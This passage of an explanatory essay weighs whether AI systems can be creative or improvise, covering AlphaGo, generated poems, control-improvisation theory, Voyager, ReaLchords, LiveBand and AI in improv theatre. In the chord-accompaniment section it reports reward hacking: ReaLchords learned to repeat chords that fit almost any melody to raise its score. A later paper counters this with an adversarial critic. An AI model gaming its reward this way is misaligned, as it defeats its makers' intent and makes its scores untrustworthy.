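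Evaluation is the weak point in this argument. The scoring network normally works only during training, and it scores resemblance to existing pictures, not quality. Helliwell also notes that one can read flair either as ruling out four bad cases or as demanding four good qualities. Machines do much better on the first reading. A trained generator doesn't produce its pictures by accident, but that doesn't show that it had a purpose.

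Board-game programs are more convincing examples of evaluation. Gaut thought that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was thoroughly uncreative because it searched mechanically through vast numbers of positions. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also searches, but more selectively. One network selects promising moves, another estimates the chance of winning, and the program plays out possible continuations before it moves. Lee said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," after the 37th move of one game, which no expert had expected.

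Marta Halina argued in 2021 that this search may amount to "mental scenario building", a kind of imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AlphaGo first learned from 28.4 million moves by human professionals, so it had human habits to depart from. One setting makes it simulate moves that the proposing network doesn't recommend, and it returns to those that turn out well. This is a better argument than the usual appeal to surprise, because Halina identifies a process that tries unusual moves and then checks whether they were worthwhile. The argument doesn't extend to the 100 poems, because no part of that process compares one poem with another. A poem also has no equivalent of winning, and Halina grants that AlphaGo's abilities are limited to its own domain.

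### Songs that nobody planned

Some of the best evidence against the intentional agency condition comes from songwriters who try not to intend their songs, quoted by Langland-Hassan (2026) in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*. Paul Simon consciously avoids thinking about what a song should say, because otherwise he writes only what he saw on television or read in the paper. Neil Young stops writing as soon as he starts thinking, and begins again when an idea arrives "out of nowhere".

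Their songs aren't accidents either, so Langland-Hassan looks for something between intention and luck. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, not by luck or because the guitar intended it. In the same way, he argues, genes and experience have tuned Young to be a distinctive songwriter, and training tunes the millions of connections in a neural network.

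The songwriters' reports are weaker evidence than they seem. Young doesn't plan his ideas, but he sits down to write and notices when an idea has run out. Pollock claimed to paint in a kind of trance and left handprints and cigarette butts behind without noticing, yet Paul and Stokes treat his painting as a web of intentional actions. Their account requires the artist to intend the activity, but not every detail. They can therefore say that Young's unplanned ideas arise while he is doing something intentionally, and ask what, if anything, the model does intentionally.

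Tuning explains how the poems differ from the spill. Training made the model's random draws tend to make sense, while nobody arranged the paint pots so that knocking them over would tend to produce good pictures. But all 100 poems came from the same tuned network, so tuning can't explain what sets the three excellent ones apart. Pearson and colleagues add that a single success could still be a fluke, and that a tuned source might produce the same thing for ever. A guitar in open tuning, for example, sounds the same chord each time its open strings are strummed.

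Langland-Hassan has a different worry about current AI. People want to know what a work expresses about the individual who made it, and a model trained on nearly everything may have no perspective of its own to express.

### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues start from tuning and add a requirement that success be repeatable. They argue that when we call something creative, we infer that it has a creative ability. By this they mean an internal organisation that has already produced something new and valuable and could do so again, through a process that is not merely random. This ability must also be the main cause of the work in question. If Picasso had made a picture by tripping over his paints, his creative ability would have had nothing to do with it.

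Nobody can see an ability directly, so observers rely on signs. The most obvious is repeated success. Other signs are that the source adapts to obstacles, that someone designed it for the job, that its output varies in a way that is neither mechanical nor purely random, that it carries out a stated intention, and that it can explain the result well afterwards. None of these is necessary. Intention is therefore one kind of evidence of ability. For example, a snooker player who names the pocket before the shot gives us reason to think that the ball didn't go in by luck.

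Language models' explanations of their own work are poor evidence of why they produced it. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 why it had written a poem the way it did, its answer mentioned choosing an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB.

An obvious difficulty is people who succeed only once. Emily Brontë published a single novel. Pearson and colleagues answer that *Wuthering Heights* took countless smaller creative feats, which are reason enough to think she could have written another. Brainard gives a more awkward example, Ted, a teenager who does nothing but watch short videos. One day he thinks of an original joke, makes props and films it with a sibling's help, then goes back to watching videos and never makes another. Pearson and colleagues could say Ted has an ability he hardly ever uses. But his video would be no less creative if he could never have had another good idea. This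 suggests that its creativity depends on how he made it, and that his ability to make others is only evidence about that.

They also describe the machines incorrectly, writing that human input continually modifies a model's weights and that the sampling settings make it select tokens that are less likely "but not random". In normal use the weights stay fixed, and the tokens are random draws with unequal probabilities. Training sets those probabilities, which keeps the poems from being merely random.

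Some philosophers accept that intention lies behind such poems but assign it to the people who built, trained and prompted the model. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people could accurately envision the output. But if a lack of foresight ruled out creative intention, it would rule it out for artists in general. Gaut argues that nobody who is being creative can know precisely in advance both what they will make and how they will make it, and John Cage couldn't foresee his coin tosses. Pearson and colleagues' better reply is that a short request contributes very little to the result, so whoever typed "write a poem" did not do much to make three of the poems excellent.

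### The spread of "creative AI"

The case for the intentional agency condition rests largely on what sounds right to say, so a change in how people talk would weaken it. Pearson and colleagues looked for such a change in two large collections of English text, Google's collection of books up to 2022 and online news from 2010 to 2022. They searched both for the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in the books from about 2017, and there was also a recent rise in the news.

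They present this only as suggestive evidence. A writer may use the phrase to deny that AI can be creative or to report the debate neutrally, and even one who uses it approvingly may not have thought carefully about the question. They would also like to see the same searches done in other languages.

The evidence has further weaknesses that the paper doesn't mention. The searches show that the phrase "creative AI" has spread, but they show little about what people mean by it. It can simply mean AI for creative work, as "creative software" means software for designers. The paper also doesn't compare the phrase with mentions of AI in general. If writing about AI grew tenfold while the same small share of it called AI creative, the phrase would also become ten times as common. And the data stop in 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and most people had not yet tried a chatbot that writes poems.

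### Were the three poems lucky?

Luck determined which particular seed gave an excellent poem, but the model's ability may explain why some seeds did. We don't conclude that a photographer who takes 100 pictures and keeps three has no ability just because they couldn't say beforehand which three would be good.

A low success rate is therefore no objection, provided that it holds up in further attempts. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. If the rate is 3 percent, a new batch of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one excellent poem. If the model wrote an excellent poem only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of finding three or more in the first 100 would be about one in six million. A few more batches would show whether the rate holds up. Comparing a single human poem with a single machine poem, as Holyoak (2026) did in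 *Human versus artificial creativity*, can reveal differences in how the two were written, but not how often either writer succeeds.

A steady rate is still not enough, because spills could have one too. If someone knocked over paints 100 times a day and about three canvases a day turned out beautiful, that would be as repeatable as the poems. Snowflakes are more reliable than either. A more useful sign is that the source responds to requests. If someone asks for a poem about a lighthouse keeper that never mentions the sea, excellent poems that fit the request may still appear at roughly the old rate, whereas asking for a particular picture would not change what the spills produce.

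Other findings would count against the model. The three poems might closely copy poems in the training data, in which case the skill was the original poets'. They might be nearly identical except for their nouns. Or they might only reflect one reader's taste, since anyone who reads 100 poems will probably like a few. To rule that out, several readers would have to pick the same three independently.

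Another test, based on Gaut's requirement of evaluation, would be to give the model all 100 poems in random order and ask it to choose the best three. Choosing at random, it would pick at least two of the readers' three favourites only about once in 550 tries. A model that did this regularly could judge its own work, even though it had not used that ability when it wrote the poems.

If the model kept succeeding on unfamiliar requests, and its poems were not copies or near-copies, the comparison with spilled paint would fail. The model would have a real ability to write excellent poems, though it would also write many bad ones. These tests would not show that it intended to write the excellent ones.

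### Do agents intend what they make?

Many current systems are agents, so plain sampling may be the wrong example. An agent runs a language model in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools, look at the results and try again. If told to write one excellent poem, an agent might draft 100, compare them and revise the best three. It seems to be pursuing a goal, which sounds a lot like acting on an intention.

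In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that generating and then evaluating closely resembles the creative process as the psychologist Teresa Amabile describes it, and that it makes up for something language models lack on their own. But they deny that agents have intentions, because the task comes from outside, the agent can't decline to respond, the underlying model learns nothing from the experience, and each step is still a prediction of likely text. They see a lack of consciousness as the underlying reason for these limits.

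Several of these objections would exclude people as well. Langland-Hassan points out that patrons and editors have always given artists their tasks. Working for the love of it may help people be creative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports mixed evidence. In one study, children made less creative drawings when researchers offered them a prize, while in another, students came up with more creative story titles when offered money. One historian argues that the Poles broke the German Enigma code before the French did because they were more afraid of invasion, and that motive doesn't make their solution less creative. Describing each prediction an AI system makes doesn't show that no goal guides the whole, just as a neuron-by-neuron description of a poet could leave out that she wants to finish the poem.

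The harder issue is whether an intention has to be conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to anything whose behaviour we can predict well by doing so. AI agents often meet that standard. If someone blocks one route to finishing a task and the agent finds another, we can predict this better from its goal than from a list of its usual steps. Helliwell (2024) similarly argues in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* that the reasons for requiring agency for creativity don't call for intentional action, and that a minimal kind of goal-directedness is enough.

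Tom McClelland, who argued in 2026 that AI can be creative without intentional agency, is less impressed when defenders of machine creativity declare that agency doesn't need consciousness. They lose nothing by saying so, and their opponents have no reason to agree. Pearson and colleagues quote him calling the result a "dialectical stalemate".

The spilled paint example helps resolve part of the stalemate. The visitor was conscious and no doubt had intentions, such as getting across the room, but those intentions had no connection to the picture. An agent that throws out 97 drafts because they fall short of the request has aims that are connected to its work, whether or not it is conscious. The spilled paint did the most to make intention seem necessary, but it supports a weaker requirement, that something must steer the work towards being good.

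The argument from praise is harder to answer. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, even compensating for an open window, but nobody gives it credit. If calling a poem creative always means holding its maker responsible for it, then pursuing a goal isn't enough, and the maker would also need whatever makes people responsible for what they do. Consciousness may well be part of that, and nobody has a reliable test for it in a machine, though researchers can still use the tests for luck without one.

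## What would it take for a machine to improvise?

Improvisers decide what to do as they go, and they can't take back what the audience has already heard. An agent that drafts 100 poems, throws out 97 and revises the rest may be creative, but it isn't improvising.

In a 1976 article called *Improvisation*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that people improvise nearly all the time. Someone who answers an unexpected question or steers around a fallen branch faces a situation that has never occurred in exactly that form. They have to apply a skill they already have and adjust it to the new situation, so they are neither just guessing nor just following a routine.

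Ryle's account of improvisation requires neither randomness nor an audience. By his standard, an AI agent that finds another way to finish its task after someone blocks its first approach is a better candidate for improvising than a program that plays random notes, because the random notes draw on no skill and have nothing to do with the situation.

In 1984, the American philosopher Philip Alperson described musical improvisation as composing a piece while performing it. A language model that displays each token as soon as it draws it does something similar. Once "laundry" has appeared in the poem about the moon, the model has to continue from there. Many newer models write a long draft before they answer, which is more like composing in advance. Alperson also thought that listeners attend to the act of making the music as well as to the music itself, and few people read a chatbot's poem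 that way.

### Choosing at random among safe options

Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist whose jazz program plays like a moderately competent beginner, asked what a mind has to compute in order to improvise. A soloist playing two notes per beat at 200 beats per minute has 0.15 seconds for each note, which is too little time to generate notes freely and discard the bad ones. Johnson-Laird concluded that the rules of the style must exclude everything that would sound wrong before the player chooses a note. If several notes are left, the player can pick one at random.

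Suppose a pianist has just played an E over a C major chord, and the rules call for a higher note from the same chord, no more than an octave away. That leaves G, C and the next E. Any of them will do, so the pianist can choose at random. The theory requires only that the rules leave the choice open, not that the choice be random in any deep sense.

Designers of music software face the same shortage of time. Browne (2025) points out in *The Shape of Surprise* that a program working offline can produce many candidates and let the user keep the best, while a live system has little chance to filter out its mistakes. A search like FunSearch can produce thousands of failures because it has no audience. Somax 2, a live system, listens to musicians and answers by recombining fragments of existing music. It makes random choices, but only among material that already has the right style.

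### Don't jazz players just reuse patterns?

Davies (2026), in *the nature of improvisation*, recalls an interview in which a successful jazz musician, possibly the saxophonist David Sanborn, called most improvisation a bit of a trick in which players join up patterns they already know. He had done this on most of his best work and felt he had truly improvised at only a few moments in his career, though he believed a very small number of players improvised that way all the time.

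Davies could not find the interview again, so this is weak evidence. The claim about patterns has better support. In 2014 Martin Norgaard analysed 48 solos by Charlie Parker and reported that about four fifths of the notes began a four-interval pattern that Parker used more than once. This doesn't show that Parker had memorised the patterns, because a player who follows the same rules every night will also repeat himself. Johnson-Laird added that memory can't be the whole explanation, since somebody had to invent the patterns.

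Even if every pattern came from memory, the player would still have to decide which one to play next. With 100 patterns and room for eight of them, there are $100^8$, or ten million billion, possible solos. People reuse words in conversation too, but Ryle counted conversation as improvised. A solo is improvised if the player chooses patterns in response to what is happening at the time. A saxophonist who would have played the same eight patterns whatever the drummer did wasn't improvising with the drummer.

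If this is right, the objection that machines only recombine what they have learned doesn't show that they can't improvise. But recombining alone isn't enough to count as improvising either.

### A definition with numbers in it

Computer scientists at Berkeley have turned part of the jazz player's task into mathematics. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, started from programs that play variations on a melody. Such a program should obey the rules of the style and stay recognisably close to the melody, and it should not play the same thing every time. Let $I$ be the set of melodies that the rules allow, $A$ the preferred melodies among them, and $D(w)$ the probability that the program plays the melody $w$. The program then has to satisfy

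$$\Pr[w\in I]=1,\qquad \Pr[w\in A]\ge 1-\varepsilon,\qquad D(w)\le\rho \text{ for every } w$$

The first condition is a hard constraint, which every output must meet. The second is a soft constraint, which an output may fail to meet with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The third forces variety by capping the probability of any single melody at $\rho$.

Since no melody can have a probability above $\rho$, the program needs at least $1/\rho$ allowed melodies for the probabilities to add up to 1. By the same reasoning, it needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\rho$ preferred melodies. Fremont and colleagues proved that when there are enough of both, a suitable program always exists.

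Suppose the rules allow 20 melodies, 8 of them are preferred, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the program must play a preferred melody at least 80 percent of the time.

| Cap on each melody (ρ) | Allowed melodies needed | Preferred melodies needed | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | Yes, but only just |
| 0.05 | 20 | 16 | No |

With a cap of 0.1, each preferred melody must have a probability of exactly 0.1, which adds up to 0.8. The other 12 can share the remaining 0.2. With a cap of 0.05, the eight preferred melodies can total at most 0.4. The designer would then have to find eight more good melodies, or accept a non-preferred melody at least 60 percent of the time.

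The definition leaves out most of what Ryle and Alperson cared about. Fremont and colleagues note that a program can always meet it in "nearly the most trivial possible way". The program flips a biased coin to choose between two finished lists, then picks a melody at random from the chosen list. Someone could write all 20 melodies months before the performance, leaving the program only to pick one and play it. The definition also counts two melodies as different if they differ by a single note, so all 20 could be the same tune with different endings.

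### Adding another player

The program with two lists has no partner to respond to. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) adds a second player, who takes turns with the program and may make any move the rules of the game allow. The program has to meet all three conditions whatever that player does.

Their simplest example is a counter that starts at 0. Two players take turns for four moves, and each move raises the counter by one, lowers it by one or leaves it alone. The program moves first. It must keep the counter between −2 and 2, and the counter must finish at 0 or above at least half the time. No sequence of moves may have a probability above one half. One solution is to flip a coin for variety and move to +1 or −1 accordingly. After the other player's turn, the program returns to that number, which keeps the counter within bounds.

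Fremont and Seshia also applied the method to a simulated patrol drone that had to visit four places in 30 moves without hitting another drone. The resulting controller never gave any one course of events a probability above about two in a trillion.

This is much closer to playing with a partner, but the designer still has to list every move and every acceptable outcome in advance, whereas Ryle's improviser can meet something nobody listed. The guarantee also suits playing against an opponent better than playing with a fellow musician. It requires the program to stay within the rules whatever the other player does, but it doesn't require the program to build on the other player's moves unless a rule requires it.

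The cap on probabilities also has a flaw when the surroundings are random. Suppose a partner picks one of 20 phrases at random and the program always gives the same reply to each. Every exchange has a probability of 0.05, which satisfies a cap of 0.05 even though the program has added no variety. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) replaces the cap with causal entropy, which measures how uncertain the program's next move is, given everything that has happened so far. Causal entropy would be zero in this example because the partner's phrase determines the program's reply.

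### Voyager

Musicians had been playing with improvising machines long before anyone wrote these definitions. The American trombonist and composer George Lewis developed one, Voyager, in the 1980s. He thought improvisation would make a good version of the Turing test because the machine would have to respond to the unexpected.

According to *Composing Improvisors* (Macaulay, 2022), Voyager has 64 software "players", each controlling one voice. One routine groups the players and chooses how each group will play, including its volume, its timbre and which of fifteen methods it uses to make melodies. Another routine keeps averages of features of the human musicians' playing, such as pitch and loudness, and uses them to shape Voyager's response. Voyager can also start playing by itself.

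Lewis used random numbers for many of these choices, within limits he set. A group of voices may imitate the human player, do the opposite, or play independently. This makes Voyager less predictable than a machine that always follows, but it also makes its listening harder to judge, since a surprising reply might have nothing to do with what the human just played.

Musicians who have performed with Voyager say it resembles a human improviser with a style of its own. Macaulay takes these reports seriously but also lists what Voyager lacks. It doesn't recognise when a performance is over, so somebody has to switch it off, and it doesn't invent new sets of pitches. Macaulay also doubts that Voyager can notice a habit and break it, as a human player can, if only by falling back on another habit.

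Macaulay then proposes a test. If Voyager only followed fixed habits, it would play the same music whenever it performed in exactly the same circumstances. Macaulay says the music would differ, and takes this as a sign of more than mechanical repetition. But new random numbers are enough to make two performances differ, so the test can't distinguish creativity from a change of random seed.

### Changing the key halfway through

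A better test changes what the partner plays and measures whether the machine follows. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, did this with a model that plays chords under a live melody. ReaLchords divides time into sixteenth notes. At each step it chooses a chord using only the melody and chords so far:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x_{<t},\,y_{<t})$$

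Here $x$ is the melody, $y$ is the sequence of chords, and $x_{<t}$ is the melody before step $t$. Like a human accompanist, the model has to choose each chord before it receives the note that the chord will accompany.

The researchers first trained a model to predict the chords that accompany 38,000 pop melodies. During this stage the model always receives the correct preceding chords, so it isn't trained to recover from mistakes. In a performance it receives its own preceding chords, including the wrong ones.

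They gave it that practice with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score. The model accompanied whole melodies, and other models, trained to tell real pairs of melody and chords from mismatched ones, scored the result. Training also pushed it to choose more like a teacher model that could see the rest of the melody, which encouraged it to anticipate. The table shows how much of the time the melody note belonged to the chord.

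| Source of the chords | Melody note in the chord |
|---|---|
| Model trained only on songs | 37% |
| ReaLchords | 48% |
| ReaLchords-M, also scored on short fragments | 54% |
| Teacher that sees the whole melody | 64% |
| Original songs | 71% |

For the test, Wu and colleagues moved the melody up six semitones at beat 17. A melody in C major, for example, moves to F sharp major, which shares only two notes with C major, so chords that fitted before will mostly clash. After the change, every model's chords fitted the melody less well. The model trained only on songs never recovered, and in one example it continued its own chord progression regardless of the melody. The chords from both versions of ReaLchords soon fitted the new key as well as they had fitted the old one.

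The models also often stay silent for a few beats at the start of a piece, which they learned to do without being told to. Wu and colleagues compare this with human players, who may wait several bars when they improvise with a stranger. The models' silence has a simpler explanation, which is that silence lowered their score in training, but a bad guess could lower it more.

### The same two chords

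ReaLchords produced better harmony but less variety. A chord that fits almost any melody scores well every time, so the model learned to favor such chords. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its makers wanted.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, added a critic that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. If $D$ is the critic's estimate that a sequence is real, the model receives an extra reward of

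$$R=-\log(1-D)$$

A dull sequence that the critic rates at 0.1 earns a reward of about 0.11, and one rated at 0.5 earns about 0.69. The critic keeps learning as the model improves, so one trick won't earn high ratings for long. The original scores for fitting the melody still apply, and they penalise realistic chords that don't fit what the partner plays.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. In one task, they improvised in one key and changed to another halfway through. On average, the musicians rated the new system highest for how well it matched the melody, how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant only for speed of adaptation and control. One musician said that the new system "was listening", and another said of ReaLchords, "it just keeps giving me the same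 two chords".

The simulations in the same project are a reason to be careful with such remarks. When the partner was a melody program trained to adapt to its accompanist, the model trained only on songs appeared to be the best. With human musicians it wasn't, and one of them complained that its chords didn't really match. If a partner adapts enough, it can be hard to tell that the machine isn't adapting. The same might be true of Voyager, whose partners were expert improvisers and used to making sense of whatever they heard. Changing the melody by a fixed amount avoids this problem, because the melody doesn't adapt to the machine.

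Other researchers have removed some of the remaining restrictions. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (2026) introduces StreamMUSE, which places no musical constraints on the melody a user plays. *LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) works directly with sound instead of notes and chords. It plays about a tenth of a second ahead of what it has heard, to allow time for its calculations, and runs on a consumer graphics card. Nineteen listeners rated from 1 to 5 how well its parts fitted the other instruments. LiveBand scored 3.4, compared with 2.2 for an earlier system and 4.1 for real recordings.

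### A partner's change and a random number

LiveBand makes it easy to compare the effects of a partner with the effects of chance, because at every step it receives one input that represents the music so far and another that is a fresh set of 32 random numbers. Changing either input will change what LiveBand plays. Someone who measured only how much the output changed could not tell which input was responsible.

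If an engineer swaps one set of random numbers for another, LiveBand should play a different part that suits the music about as well. But if the engineer puts a part it played for one song under another song, the part will probably clash. The random numbers carry no information about the music, so no part can be right or wrong for them.

This suggests a measurement. Let a machine accompany two melodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$, with the accompaniments $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let $F(a,m)$ be how well an accompaniment fits a melody. Then swap the accompaniments:

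$$R=\tfrac12\left[F(a_1,m_1)+F(a_2,m_2)\right]-\tfrac12\left[F(a_1,m_2)+F(a_2,m_1)\right]$$

Suppose one melody is in C major and the other in F sharp major. With the right accompaniments, the melody note belongs to the chord 54 percent of the time for one melody and 50 percent for the other. After the swap, these figures fall to 20 and 24 percent. The average drops from 52 to 22 percent, so the responsiveness $R$ is 30 percentage points. A program that picks its chords at random would score about zero on average, however much its chords depended on the seed.

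Chance can still be useful to a responsive player. In Johnson-Laird's theory, what the player has just heard helps rule out most notes, and the player chooses at random from the rest. Without chance, a system might give the same reply to every partner who played the same phrase. If it used only random numbers, its output would vary but would not respond to what its partner played.

Responsiveness isn't enough for improvisation either. Some guitar pedals add a second note at a fixed distance above each note played. Such a pedal would score very well on this test, but it makes no decisions. A sceptic might say the same of ReaLchords. After training, the weights and the seed determine its response to every possible melody, so on this view all its decisions were made in advance.

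But fixing a rule is different from working out what it implies. A melody of 64 notes with 12 choices for each can take more than $10^{69}$ forms, and nobody has computed replies to more than a tiny share of them. The machine works out its reply only when somebody plays the melody. The pedal also follows a rule, but anyone can state that rule in a sentence and predict the result. ReaLchords has to take account of both the recent melody and its own earlier chords, and sometimes has to repair a mistake. This looks more like applying a skill to a new situation, as Ryle described, although whether it counts as deciding depends partly on what "deciding" means. Mogensen argues in *Computation, Creativity, and Improvised Music* that a computer "listens" only by calculating features of the sound and that its creativity is of a different category from a person's, but that it can still know how to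 improvise and contribute to what the group creates.

### The rerun argument

Anyone can restore a model to an earlier state and run it again with another seed, as often as they like, while a human performance happens only once. Some people think this makes the machine's version less than a performance. Their argument owes much to *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had never wanted to frame any of the pictures he made with AI, because he could refresh the page and get a thousand others that were equally good on average. He argues that AI is "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible", and so in a sense never commits to anything, whereas people who present a work as their own have made one definite choice in a limited life.

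Aaronson was talking about art in general, but his argument seems even more natural for improvisation, where much of the attraction is being there when it happens. He admits that the argument is "completely unfair" to AI, because a machine could make its mark as human geniuses did if everyone agreed not to look at the 10,000 other things it might have produced.

Aaronson also considers whether people could one day be copied and rerun. Quantum mechanics forbids a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's identity depends on detail that fine, nobody could copy a pianist and rerun the performance, even in principle, though Aaronson leaves open whether it does. Giving a digital AI a source of quantum noise would not make it equally hard to copy. In a reply to a reader, he points out that someone could disconnect the source and still see basically the same intelligent behaviour,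 which would then be easy to copy.

One reply is that being able to rerun a performance doesn't show how it first came about. Suppose a machine plays with a trumpeter on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the only copy of its weights is lost. Nobody can run the machine again, but the loss can't have made Tuesday's playing an improvisation if it wasn't one already. Likewise, if somebody could return the trumpeter to an earlier state and rerun the performance, that wouldn't show the trumpeter had been reading from a score.

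Another reply is that a duet with a human can't be rerun, because resetting the machine doesn't reset the person. The trumpeter remembers the first version and would probably play something else. An engineer could replay a recording of the trumpet to the machine, but the recording would not react to the machine's new chords. So the argument applies fully only to machines that play alone or with other machines.

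Jazz musicians also record several takes of the same tune, and record companies have released many of Parker's rejected ones. Nobody concludes from this that the chosen take wasn't improvised. Aaronson could answer that Parker was a slightly different person by the third take and could make only so many. Both points are true, and they help explain why listeners treasure the takes that exist. But scarcity can make a performance valuable without determining whether the player improvised it.

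The rest of the argument concerns risk. Neither a pianist nor ReaLchords can take back a chord after it has sounded, but only the pianist can be embarrassed by it. If improvising requires having something to lose, current machines don't improvise. But Ryle's account has no such requirement, and a person who improvises alone has very little to lose either.

### How far current systems get

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) mentions a survey of 184 live music agents, so a general verdict can't be fair to all of them. The table gives a rough verdict for the systems with the best evidence.

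| Requirement | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Playing in time, with no chance to revise | Yes |
| Recovering when the partner changes key | Yes, with the right training |
| Staying varied while fitting the partner | Mostly, since the critic was added |
| Coping with events of a kind that nobody planned for | Mostly no |
| Leading as well as following | Mostly no, though Voyager can start by itself |
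| Learning from the performance | No, beyond what stays in the model's input |
| Deciding, as opposed to computing a reply | Disputed |
| Intending to play, or having something at stake | Disputed, including whether improvising requires it |
| Being impossible to rerun | No, but this is probably not a requirement |

The fourth row shows the most serious failure by Ryle's standard. ReaLchords represents only melody notes and chords, so if the singer forgets the words and starts clapping, it cannot register what happened, whereas a pianist might clap back. LiveBand would at least receive the sound. General-purpose agents can handle a much wider range of surprises, but few of them have to respond within a tenth of a second.

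The fifth row reflects a design choice. In both projects, Wu and colleagues assume that the melody leads and the chords follow, and the melodies used to train the accompanist did not change in response to its chords. In a good duet, each player reacts to the other. Training two such models together would be an obvious next step, and the 2025 project lists it as future work.

A machine that accompanies an unfamiliar musician through an unannounced key change improvises in Ryle's sense, though only within a narrow range of situations. A language model that answers a single request using a random seed has a weaker claim to improvising. It composes as it goes, as Alperson's account requires, but after the request arrives, the only unexpected things it has to respond to are in its own output.

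## When does calling a machine creative describe it, and when is it projection?

Projection means attributing to a system a capacity that belongs to an observer, a user or the maker. It can happen in improvised theatre, where actors learn to accept whatever a partner says and build on it. If one actor says that the moon is late with the rent, the other might play its landlord. A good actor can do this whether the line came from a quick-witted partner or from a slip of paper in a hat, and the audience may then credit the source of the line with wit that the second actor supplied.

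### Actors who can justify any line

According to *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (2021), improvisers train themselves to switch off deliberate control and let automatic responses guide and justify the scene. Computer scientist and actor Piotr Mirowski and robotics researcher Kory Mathewson saw a chance to test a machine on people with this skill. Their paper *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test* (2017) starts from the idea that the best improvisers can make any partner look talented. By then they had put a language model on stage in 30 shows, for almost 3,000 people in total.

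*Improbotics* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2018) describes a show in which an actor called the Cyborg hears a chatbot's lines through headphones and says them aloud. An operator types in what is happening in the scene. The chatbot, which was trained on film subtitles, generates ten replies, and the program displays the four it rates most probable. The operator sends one or more of these to the Cyborg, or rejects them all. The Cyborg gives the line a tone and a gesture, and the other actors work it into the story.

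The performers knew how much of this work they were doing themselves. One compared it to "performing with a very new improvisor with strange impulses". Another said people had to carry the plot because the Cyborg rarely brought back an important character or object. Spectators rated the performers' control over events higher than the performers did, though only 57 spectators and 22 performers answered the questions.

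In Actor's Nightmare, an older improv game, one actor reads a character's lines from a randomly chosen play and the others make sense of them. The playwright knew nothing about the scene, so laughter at these lines is no evidence that their source understood it. The chatbot's lines were a little more relevant to the scene. If the operator gave it the words "ship" and "pirate", it would probably write about seafaring and sword fights. Mathewson and Mirowski note that its lines fitted the theme, unlike lines from a play, but lacked the continuity that a play's lines have.

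*Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on 26 performances in Edinburgh in 2023, with lines from ChatGPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The company noticed that these better models gave reasonable answers, which seemed to take some of the humour out of the scenes, because much of the fun had come from watching actors rescue absurd lines. Mirowski had put off using ChatGPT because, he told DIGIT, it might be "a bit too good and a bit too obvious".

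If the audience had been laughing at the model's wit, a more capable model should have been funnier. The company had the impression that newer models were less funny, but it didn't measure this. Even if they were, the reason may be that their makers had trained them to be helpful and harmless, which tends to produce bland replies.

The Edinburgh audiences noticed the AI's limits. In a survey with about 100 to 150 responses per question, they gave it an average of 76 out of 100 for being "ignorant of the scenes" and 33 for how naturally it communicated. Yet more than half thought it responded to what was happening on stage. Both judgements may be fair, since a curator was picking the most suitable lines from a continuous stream.

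People also attributed the machine's failings to humans. In two of six London shows in 2018, some spectators mistook an actor who was making up their own lines for the Cyborg. Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025), in *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, add that actors later invented ways to "sound like an AI" to confuse the audience. They also describe Gunter Lösel's 2019 production *More than Human*, whose cast followed the Dadaists and did not try to justify the AI's lines. This approach gives a better idea of what the lines are like without the actors' help, though people who go to a Dada show may enjoy nonsense for its own sake.

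The models have improved, but people still do part of the work. Confino (2025) reports in *Why a DeepMind AI researcher thinks there's a connection* that actors in Mirowski's company now wear smart glasses, read several suggested lines and pick one. The company's 2026 show has eleven performers and a full-time operator. Reuters' *The promise and perils of AI in theatre* (2026) quotes Mirowski as saying, "For us, adding AI means adding a human."

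### The Lovelace effect

Natale and Henrickson (2022), in *The Lovelace Effect*, use that name for situations in which people perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative. They named it after Ada Lovelace partly because she thought about how people would react to the Analytical Engine. She warned that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing at first, then undervalue it when they find they expected too much.

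Natale and Henrickson argue that the way people present a system can matter as much as how it works. The same picture may look more like art in a gallery than on an engineer's screen. They also hold that a computer's creativity is always a projection by the people who use or observe it. In an article for general readers, they write that "no computer is objectively creative".

Natale and Henrickson's examples support the weaker claim, that presentation affects what people call creative, but not the stronger one. A high price can make people enjoy a wine more without changing the wine. Similarly, FunSearch's cap set is larger than the previous record however it is presented. Natale and Henrickson could reply that its size is a fact, while calling its discovery creative applies a human standard. That is true, but so does calling Picasso creative. If applying a human standard makes creativity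 a projection, it does so for people as well as computers.

Simon Colton, a British researcher who built an art program called The Painting Fool, distinguishes being creative from being perceived as creative. In 2008 he imagined two identical paintings of coloured dots. In the first, the artist placed the dots at random. In the second, each dot stood for a friend of the artist, and its colour showed how the artist felt about that friend. Colton expected people to value the second painting more. He concluded that people would judge software by how it works as well as by what it makes, and would call it creative only if they thought it had skill, appreciation and imagination.

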